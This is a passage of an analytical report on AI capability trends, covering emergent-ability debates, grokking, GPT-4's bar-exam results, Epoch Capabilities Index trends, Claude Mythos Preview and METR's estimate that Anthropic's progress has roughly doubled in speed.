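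In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues replied that some thresholds remain even with better scoring. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of 12 tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four (two exams and two sets of mathematics problems), models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

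Du and colleagues rescored the two exams using the probability that a model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. The Brier score, for which lower is better, improved earlier because models became less confident in wrong answers, without getting better at finding the right ones. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25 percent gets a Brier score of (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and models whose loss was still above the threshold did no better than that.

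This is good evidence for a threshold but weaker evidence for a jump, because scores climbed gradually after the models passed it. Du and colleagues also didn't rescore the mathematics problems. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens, so it can't be compared with the Chinchilla losses above. Thresholds in model size are even less permanent. Du and colleagues note that LLaMA-13B, with more training data and better filtering, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

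The two sides' results are compatible. All-or-nothing scoring explains the arithmetic cases well and the exams less well. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that language models can't have them.

Forecasting which tasks will improve smoothly is still difficult. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or followed an S-shaped curve. The set-up also mattered, since one common-sense test gave an irregular curve in one study and a smooth one in another. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), carefully chosen scores reduce these irregularities but don't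 eliminate them, and loss is a good guide to ability only when the training data stay the same.

### Sudden changes inside a model

The best-known example of an abrupt change in the model itself is grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. They trained small networks on artificial problems such as 12-hour clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. A network first memorises its training examples and gets nearly all of them right, but does no better than chance on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples rises sharply because it has learned the rule.

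Scoring by accuracy makes even grokking look more sudden than it is. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the change is less striking on a chart of loss. Measurements inside the network can also reveal steady progress during the long period when accuracy is flat.

Researchers can sometimes watch a mechanism form in a language model. One example is the induction head, a small circuit that continues repeated patterns. If "Aunt Dahlia" appeared earlier in a text and the latest word is "Aunt", the circuit predicts "Dahlia". It relies on another circuit, the previous-token head, which labels each token with the one before it. The induction head finds the token labelled "Aunt", which is "Dahlia", and copies it.

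Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured both circuits in Pythia, a family of public models whose developers saved copies during training. After 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token head was forming, but seeing a random sequence a second time barely improved the models' predictions. In the next saved copies, at about 2.1 billion tokens, repetition lowered the loss by 9.7, meaning the models gave the right token about 16,000 times as much probability. The change happened between these two saves, so they can't show exactly how abrupt it was.

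Howe then trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting values. They learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The models learned to copy in almost the same order as their previous-token heads formed, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The heads gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15 percent of the training run. Training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

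Howe's forecasting rule, fixed in advance, was correct to within a 300-step window for 19 of 20 new models in two set-ups. It failed in an artificial language where the previous-token head was useful in itself. There, the circuit also formed in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning to copy, so the rule gave a false alarm for each. Requiring a second warning sign removed these errors. This is the strongest recent evidence that a sudden skill can be predictable, but it comes from small models and a skill whose precursor researchers already knew. For most skills that people care about, nobody has identified a precursor.

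Many abrupt changes can also average into a smooth curve. Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills, ten in each week of training, and each in a single step. Its average score rises by one percentage point a week even though no skill improves gradually. If it learns the most widely used skills first, each later skill reduces the loss by less, so the loss curve flattens as a scaling law predicts.

Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind in 2023, and Schaeffer and colleagues considered it worth studying. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports some evidence for it from large-scale pretraining, where grokking happened at different times for different abilities.

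### Luck between training runs

Chance can decide whether a model acquires a skill. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

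Developers usually train only one large model of each size, so a jump between two sizes may partly reflect luck. Zhao and colleagues found the same two groups when they measured loss, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them. They also found a real minimum size, as models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide that layer was.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team ran a cheaper test with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They reset the last layers of a 500-million-parameter model to random values 80 times and retrained each version on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, some versions scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while the rest scored at least as well as guessing. A model three times larger, trained on the same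 mixture, consistently scored about as well as guessing or better. The result shows that chance can affect whether a real language model learns a skill, although much of the skill here was just answering in the right format.

### Sudden gains during reinforcement learning

All-or-nothing scoring can also cause a real jump when it is used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model gets no useful signal until it succeeds occasionally, and then it can build on those successes.

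In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this with puzzles adapted from a computer game. To sort robots by the coloured tape they carried, the model had to write a program in a programming language the researchers had invented. On one type of puzzle, a small model called Qwen3-4B found no complete solution even with 128 attempts per puzzle, and rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing.

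The researchers therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This soon stopped helping, and the rate of complete solutions was still below 1 percent, but the model now had a few successes to learn from. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps, then quickly climbed to nearly 100 percent.

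The number of successes per step helps explain the delay. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, for a total of 768. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, the model produces less than one complete solution per step on average. At 10 percent it produces about 77, so it has far more to learn from and improves faster.

The model never found a complete solution to a harder type of puzzle, even with partial credit. In a separate experiment, the same model learned to write simulations of bouncing balls, and its success rate rose suddenly to about 70 percent near step 200. It could then combine some skills it had learned separately, but it still failed almost completely on unfamiliar kinds of motion.

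These results come from artificial tasks and mostly from one small model, so they don't show how often the largest models make such jumps during training. Sun and colleagues point out that the usual averaging over easy and hard problems would hide these jumps.

### When a threshold matters to users

A threshold created by the scoring rule can still matter in practice, because many users need the whole task done. For example, a traveller has little use for an itinerary with nine correct bookings and a flight on the wrong day. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best way to score a model may depend on what people want from it.

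Suppose an insurance company has an agent that processes claims in ten independent steps, and a program can check whether a finished claim is correct. Each attempt costs $1, and a clerk charges $5 per claim. At 80 percent success per step, the agent needs about nine attempts per correct claim, so the clerk is cheaper. At 99 percent, it needs just over one. The agent becomes cheaper than the clerk at about 85 percent per step. The company might then move all its claims to the agent within weeks, even if the agent improved by only a point or two that month.

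The company could have predicted this by recording the success rate for each step as well as for finished claims. A finished-claim rate of 11 percent makes the agent look useless, but a steady rise in the step rate shows that it is getting close to doing the job. This warning works only if the steps improve gradually. If the agent lacks a skill that forms all at once, as copying did in Howe's models, the success rate for that step may stay flat until shortly before the agent can do the job.

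## What was sudden about GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, nearly three years after GPT-3 and 15 weeks after ChatGPT. Its arrival was sudden in that scores on some tests jumped and the public saw a large change all at once, but its ability was close to the long-run trend.

### The exam results

GPT-4's best-known result was its score on a simulated US bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers. OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the launch announcement, reports that the model scored around the top 10 percent of test-takers, while GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored around the bottom 10 percent. OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams. A minority of the questions appeared in its general training data, but the company considered the results representative.

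Scores also rose on tests written for AI. GPT-4 correctly answered 86.4 percent of the questions on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, compared with 70 percent for GPT-3.5, so it made less than half as many errors. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the score rose from 48 to 67 percent. OpenAI also used software to translate MMLU into other languages. In 24 of the 26 languages it tested, including Welsh and Swahili, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 had done in English.

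The bar exam result, which newspapers repeated most often, was an outlier even among these results because it showed the largest gain. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, notes that GPT-4 gained 80 percentile points over GPT-3.5 on the bar exam, but 40 on the LSAT, which US law schools use for admissions. On the GRE, a test for graduate schools, it gained 36 points in verbal reasoning and none in writing.

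### Why the bar-exam percentile was too high

GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam. The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI didn't explain how it worked out the percentile it reported. Martínez found that 298 comes close to the 90th percentile on a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score lower. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

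Martínez then compared the same score with the scores of other groups. He used national averages and pass rates to estimate the spread of scores for first-time candidates and for those who passed.

| Comparison group | GPT-3.5, whole exam | GPT-4, whole exam | GPT-4, multiple choice | GPT-4, essays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February candidates | 2nd percentile | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
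| July candidates | 1st | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 2nd | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 0 | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4 ranked much lower against qualified lawyers, especially on the essays. But GPT-3.5 ranked near the bottom of every comparison group, so GPT-4 still improved on it by about 60 percentile points even among first-time candidates.

Percentiles exaggerate some gains because most scores cluster in the middle of the range. Among first-time candidates, going from 270 to 300 points moves someone past a third of the group, while going from 340 to 370 moves them past only 6 percent. GPT-4's gain took it from far below most candidates to slightly above average.

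The raw scores look less dramatic. On the multiple-choice half of the exam, guessing gives 25 percent. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* reported a score of 50.3 percent for GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 later got about 76 percent. The right answer was among GPT-3.5's top two choices 71 percent of the time. The paper concluded in December 2022 that a language model would probably pass this half of the exam in the near future. GPT-4 did so three months later. OpenAI already had the model when the paper came out, since it spent six months preparing GPT-4 for release.

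The multiple-choice score is reliable. Martínez repeated the test 50 times and got almost exactly the same average, although a prompt without instructions or examples lowered the score to 71 percent and a carefully written one raised it to nearly 80. The essay score is weaker evidence. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays had no official marking guide or training as bar examiners, and they compared the essays with model answers that had no published scores.

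### What OpenAI predicted

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss, its average error in predicting text, using models trained with 10,000 times less computation. It measured this loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It also forecast the share of problems GPT-4 would solve in part of HumanEval, using models trained with 1,000 times less computation.

These ratios mean the forecasts relied on small models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If so, the largest model used for the loss forecast took about as much computation to train as GPT-2, released in 2019, and the largest used for the coding forecast took about a fifteenth as much as GPT-3.

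The loss forecast is good evidence that GPT-4's training continued a smooth trend, because an unexpected change in how well the model predicted text would have made the forecast wrong. The coding forecast is more interesting because it concerns something people want a model to do, but it covers only part of one test. OpenAI published no such forecast for the bar exam.

The method would have failed on at least one task, hindsight neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it turned out. Suppose somebody accepts a 90 percent chance of losing $100 for a 10 percent chance of winning $5, and happens to win. Taking the bet was still a mistake, because it loses about $90 on average. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on such questions, and the task had won a prize in a competition to find tasks with this pattern. Anyone who extended that trend would have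 expected GPT-4 to do badly, but GPT-4 reversed it. OpenAI gave this as an example of an ability that was still hard to predict.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

According to Epoch AI, most tests on which GPT-3 got a useful score had saturated before GPT-5 came out in August 2025. METR's time horizon is one of the few measures that cover GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5. The table uses METR's estimates as of 2025, and its trend row assumes the long-run doubling time of 196 days.

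| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release | May 2020 | March 2023 | August 2025 |
| Time horizon | 9 seconds | 5.4 minutes | 137 minutes |
| Increase over the previous model | – | 36-fold | 25-fold |
| Increase the trend would give | – | 37-fold | 22-fold |
| Training computation (number of operations) | 3.1 × 10²³ | About 2.1 × 10²⁵ | About 6.6 × 10²⁵ |

Both increases almost exactly match the trend, so by this measure GPT-4 was not a discontinuity. The match is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because METR used these same models to calculate the trend.

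The increases of 36-fold for GPT-4 and 25-fold for GPT-5 do not establish that GPT-4 was the bigger advance. METR's January 2026 revision put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes, which makes the second increase 61-fold. METR did not re-estimate GPT-3, but if GPT-3's old figure still holds, the first increase falls to about 23-fold and becomes the smaller of the two.

Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, which suggests instead that GPT-4 was the larger advance. On the older estimates, just over half of the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fall within that range, compared with just over a quarter of those between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The data don't settle which advance was larger.

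GPT-4 looks more sudden when compared with GPT-3.5. Its time horizon was 5.4 minutes, nine times GPT-3.5's 36 seconds. An increase that large would take about 20 months at the usual rate, but GPT-4 came out only a year after the first GPT-3.5 model. The increase was faster than usual because GPT-3.5 was behind the trend on METR's tasks and GPT-4 caught up. The comparison is rough because METR tested a later version of GPT-3.5.

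### A year in the lead

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-3.5 scores 118.6 and GPT-4 scores 125.8. That gain of about 7 points in a year is slightly below the average rate before April 2024, which Epoch AI estimates at about 8 points a year. But GPT-3.5 was already a strong model for its date. GPT-4 is about 5 points above a trend line redrawn through the 17 leading models in Epoch AI's data, or seven to eight months ahead of it.

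That would be a modest jump if it were certain, but the uncertainty range for GPT-4's score is 115 to 133, which easily includes the trend line. The leading models before GPT-4 in these data all date from December 2021 to March 2022, which is too short a period to establish a trend.

The length of GPT-4's lead is stronger evidence that it was unusual. According to Epoch AI, it had the highest ECI score for roughly a year, while the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Small errors in the scores don't explain this. Even the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Epoch AI scores four points lower than the original, stayed ahead of every competitor in the data until Claude 3 Opus arrived in February 2024.

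But rivals were also slow to catch up. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.6, less than a point more than GPT-4, so the best score had hardly moved in a year when the trend would have added about 8 points. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has since changed hands 17 times, with models staying in first place for a median of about seven weeks, and attributes this partly to fiercer competition. A model as far above the trend as GPT-4 would probably lose first place much sooner today.

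### Why the release felt like a jump

The gap between releases made GPT-4's advance look larger. Epoch AI's estimates imply that its training took about 68 times as much computation as GPT-3's, though the true figure could be from about 26 to 140. A 68-fold increase works out to about 4.5-fold a year over the time between the two models, but the public saw its effects all at once.

Researchers had built several models of intermediate ability in the meantime, but the public couldn't use them, so people who followed the research saw steps that ordinary users missed. Google's PaLM, from April 2022, has an ECI score of 115, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, from the month before, has 111. Both are well above InstructGPT, which scores 105 and was available to developers in January 2022. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 as a "test run" for GPT-4 a year before GPT-4's launch, but most people first encountered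 GPT-3.5 through ChatGPT.

People who discovered GPT-3.5 when ChatGPT launched saw a year of progress in 15 weeks. At the average rate before April 2024, the best ECI score would rise by about 2.4 points in that time, but GPT-4 scored 7.2 points higher than GPT-3.5. To these people, progress jumped about seven months ahead of the average rate, entirely because of when the models were released.

Human exams made the change easy to understand. Few people know what a lower loss means, but many know that the bar exam is hard, and a rise from the bottom tenth to the top tenth sounds like a student becoming an expert. The comparison suggested more than the test could show. Martínez points out that the bar exam's multiple-choice questions don't resemble a lawyer's work, and that a model trained on a huge amount of text is effectively taking a closed-book exam with the books open.

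Choosing benchmarks to suit the moment has a similar effect. When Epoch AI compared each major GPT model with the one before, it deliberately picked tests that were popular at the time and that the earlier model did badly on. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 made dramatic gains on them. This is a fair way to capture how progress seemed to people, but a test leaves the most room for improvement when the old model does badly on it.

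GPT-4 also drew attention because it appeared in ChatGPT, which millions of people already used, whereas GPT-3 had reached mainly developers. This audience explains the attention better than it explains what users noticed, since at first only paying subscribers could use GPT-4 in ChatGPT, with a usage limit, and developers had to join a waiting list. OpenAI wrote that the difference from GPT-3.5 "can be subtle" in casual conversation and shows mainly in complex tasks. Many people probably remember their recent surprise at ChatGPT and the news about GPT-4's exam results as one event.

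### How far models have passed GPT-4

Tests that made GPT-4 famous can no longer separate the best models. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had scored 93 percent on MMLU, and its smaller o4-mini had scored 99 percent on HumanEval. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on ECI in October 2026. That was not the highest score, but it was 40 points above GPT-4's, a gap more than five times GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5.

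Time horizons have grown even more. In March 2026, Cotra reported a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, about 200 times METR's revised figure for GPT-4. In May, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

Even so, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

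## Jumps and trends since 2024

General AI capability has risen about twice as fast since 2024 as it did in the years around GPT-4, and observers have reported several jumps in that time. Each could be a one-off step, the start of a steeper trend, or both, and forecasts depend heavily on which it is. If a measure has been rising by 8 points a year, a one-off step of 8 points puts it one year ahead of the old trend, and it stays one year ahead. If the rate doubles instead, the measure is one year ahead after one year and three years ahead after three.

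### Reasoning models

The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 was probably both a jump and a change of trend. In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and one based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve classification problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Another was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models.

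A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the scores up to a certain date, measured the prediction error over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. Because more frequent releases can look like faster progress, it also ran the analysis on data that filled in the gaps between releases, and its main conclusions held.

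The pair of lines predicted best overall on the first three measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level than earlier models and improved two to three times as fast.

The size and shape of the acceleration are less certain. On any single measure, several curves that speed up continuously did about as well as the pair of lines, so the data can't show whether progress sped up once or has been speeding up all along. The pair of lines also had an advantage because the researchers specified which models belonged to the new group. Within a few months, companies used more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, and their models began to reason at length, so the study can't separate the effects of these changes.

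On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests that the acceleration may not have shown up on this benchmark because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained them for. Another possible reason is the benchmark's short record before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate cover mostly mathematics and programming, so they don't show whether progress on other work sped up as much.

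The faster trend has lasted. The next table extends two lines from about 121, the level the ECI trend had reached when GPT-4 came out. One continues at the old rate of 8 points a year. The other switches in April 2024 to the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, 1.95 times as fast.

| Model | Old rate | Faster rate since April 2024 | Actual ECI score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 140 | 150 | 150 |
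| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | 150 | 168 | 166 |

Gemini 4 Argon is the better test because it came out after Ho and colleagues had made their estimate. It was about two years ahead of the old trend and close to the faster one. Argon did not have the highest score at the time, so the leading model may have been on the faster trend or somewhat above it. A difference of a point or two means little, since Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together whenever it adds models or benchmarks. By this rough check, a single doubling of the rate of progress in 2024 explains most of the progress in public models since then.

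### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, had come out two months earlier.

Anthropic tracks its models with AECI, its own version of ECI. AECI uses item response theory to put internal and public benchmarks on one scale, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method. AECI scores therefore can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

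In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which describes that model's tests, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of its eight leading models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it.

size = 5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months

Some readers concluded that Anthropic had made more than eight months of progress in two. This larger figure comes from a different calculation, in which Anthropic let the slope of its trend change at a chosen model. With the change at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. With the change at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28-fold. Two months at 4.28 times the old rate equals 8.6 months at the old rate.

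| Calculation | What it counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance above Anthropic's old line | Time ahead of schedule | 5.1 months |
| The same distance, plus the two months that had passed | All progress since Opus 4.6 | 7.1 months |
| Steepest fitted slope, multiplied by two months | All progress since Opus 4.6 | 8.6 months |

Most of the disagreement arises because the larger figure includes two months of progress that would have happened anyway. The rest comes from the steep slope, which implies a gain of about 11 points since Opus 4.6, whereas the distance above the old line implies about 8. The slope is unreliable because it depends so heavily on two months of data, so five months ahead of schedule is the better estimate.

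Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and was 1.0 point above the old trend line, which is less than a month of progress and within the margin of error. The evidence at that time therefore favoured a one-off step. According to leaked information, Mythos belonged to a new tier of models larger than the Opus series, so its size may explain much of the gain. Anthropic attributed the gain to human research but did not give details. However, Opus 4.7 was not a strong test of whether Mythos had sped up Anthropic's research, because the company had not had Mythos for long.

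Cybersecurity showed a similar jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people saw little difference between the two models, either because they looked at results from an early version of Mythos Preview or because both models had nearly saturated the benchmarks.

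The index mostly measures exploit development, or turning a known software vulnerability into a working attack. The evidence for a jump in AI's ability to find vulnerabilities is less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported at 21 organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so the increase may partly reflect people searching harder. In curl, a code library that several AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

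Epoch AI notes that Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at security tasks. That fits a one-off jump, although two months is too short to establish a new trend.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By November, progress at Anthropic looked more like a steeper trend. METR reached that conclusion after the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Outsiders rarely get this much access to an AI company. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points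 out that most information about AI and its risks has come from the companies themselves.

METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times.

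*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the unreleased models on METR's chart show scores still rising faster than the old trend after the jump with Mythos. This rules out a single jump with progress otherwise at its old pace, an account that Anthropic's public models alone could support. Including the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

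A jump could still explain part of the gain. In dprkay's redrawn charts, a jump at Mythos followed by a moderately steeper trend also fits the data well. The table compares these estimates.

| Data and method | Speed relative to the earlier trend |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across METR's other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
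| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay: a jump at Mythos, then a steeper trend | 1.63 |
| dprkay: the same, but with the trend changing ten weeks later | 1.69 |

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. METR's faster trend rises about 29 points a year, up from about 15. If the whole 5.8-point Mythos gain were a one-off step, the other 23 points would still be about 1.5 times the old yearly rate. The most cautious reading of Anthropic's data is therefore a step plus an acceleration of roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times, while METR's preferred reading is an acceleration of about 1.9 times with no separate step.

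The Opus models don't settle the matter. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the recent trend was even steeper, at 34.8 points a year. It can't stay that steep for long unless the Mythos trend steepens too, because the smaller Opus models would otherwise overtake the larger Mythos ones. The steepness may be due to distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. If Anthropic has been distilling Mythos into Opus, the Opus models have been catching up with a jump that had already happened.

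The estimated speed-up depends as much on the baseline as on the recent data. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. If the normal rate were 20 percent higher than METR assumed, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to 1.6. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

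### What the redactions conceal

Readers can't check METR's main conclusion because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public, redacted most of the key evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

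METR disclosed other details of the process that affect how far to trust the result. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capability before METR had reached a conclusion. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

There has been much debate over whether Anthropic has reached a twofold speed-up in research. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. According to the public version, AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

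A factor of two matters because Anthropic promised in a safety policy to treat a doubling of progress as a warning sign if AI was a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed this threshold. No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The 95 percent confidence interval around METR's estimate is more than 40 times as wide as the gap between those two numbers.

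### Larger pretraining

Larger models are the simplest explanation for the Mythos step. Anthropic could have spent more on pretraining, gained several points at once and then returned to its usual pace.

This works much less well for the year as a whole. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic kept the figures private, so outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion.

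dprkay suggests how this finding could still be compatible with a step. A company's training computation can grow at a steady rate on average while individual models fall above or below the trend. If Anthropic trained Mythos Preview with the amount expected for its date but used much less for Opus 4.7, Mythos would look like a jump next to its smaller sibling. The overall growth of computation would not have changed.

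### Reinforcement learning catching up

Reinforcement learning can produce a period of unusually fast progress because it started with a small share of training computation. Suppose a company's total training computation grows fourfold each year. If the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1 to 10 percent in one year, the computation used for it grows 40-fold. Once the share reaches 50 percent, that computation can grow at most eightfold the next year, even if the company uses all its training computation for reinforcement learning.

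On this view, the acceleration should be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after METR's January 2026 update, noted that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable part of spending. In November, METR still estimated roughly tenfold growth, so the slowdown had not yet appeared, but the prediction also covers 2027.

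In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist used the same idea to challenge the usual reading of Anthropic's progress in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024. The post pointed out that the acceleration of 2024 was mainly in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's progress did not speed up that year, but it roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had earlier. Each company therefore sped up once, and the best available models are not improving four times as fast as they did before 2024. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

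This argument fits the public ECI scores, which one doubling in 2024 can largely explain. It may also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers, since OpenAI's faster progress would already be part of the baseline. METR's other explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

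A change of leader can make an industry appear to accelerate even if no company does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year, and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with revenue of 1 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

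Capability scores can show the same effect when a faster-improving company takes the lead. That can't be the whole explanation here, because Anthropic's own trend also became steeper.

### AI speeding up AI research

METR's preferred explanation is that AI models now do enough of Anthropic's research to speed it up. Its researchers guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but call this judgement substantially uncertain. They think other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, as Lorica reports. METR's explanation is therefore compatible with nostalgebraist's, because reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could have kept it going. The two causes are also linked, since reinforcement learning made models better at programming and therefore more useful to researchers.

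The timing of changes inside Anthropic fits this account. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code each of the company's engineers added per day was constant from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

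For AI assistance to double overall progress, it would have to speed up researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, using a simple model:

effective computation = training computation × gains from better methods

Suppose training computation and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units a year while computation still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods had contributed two-thirds of the original progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

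Finding better methods takes experiments as well as people, and experiments need computing power. Cotra assumes that the two inputs are about equally important:

rate of discovery ∝ √(research labour × computation for experiments)

If computation for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up. Speeding up discovery two- to threefold therefore requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

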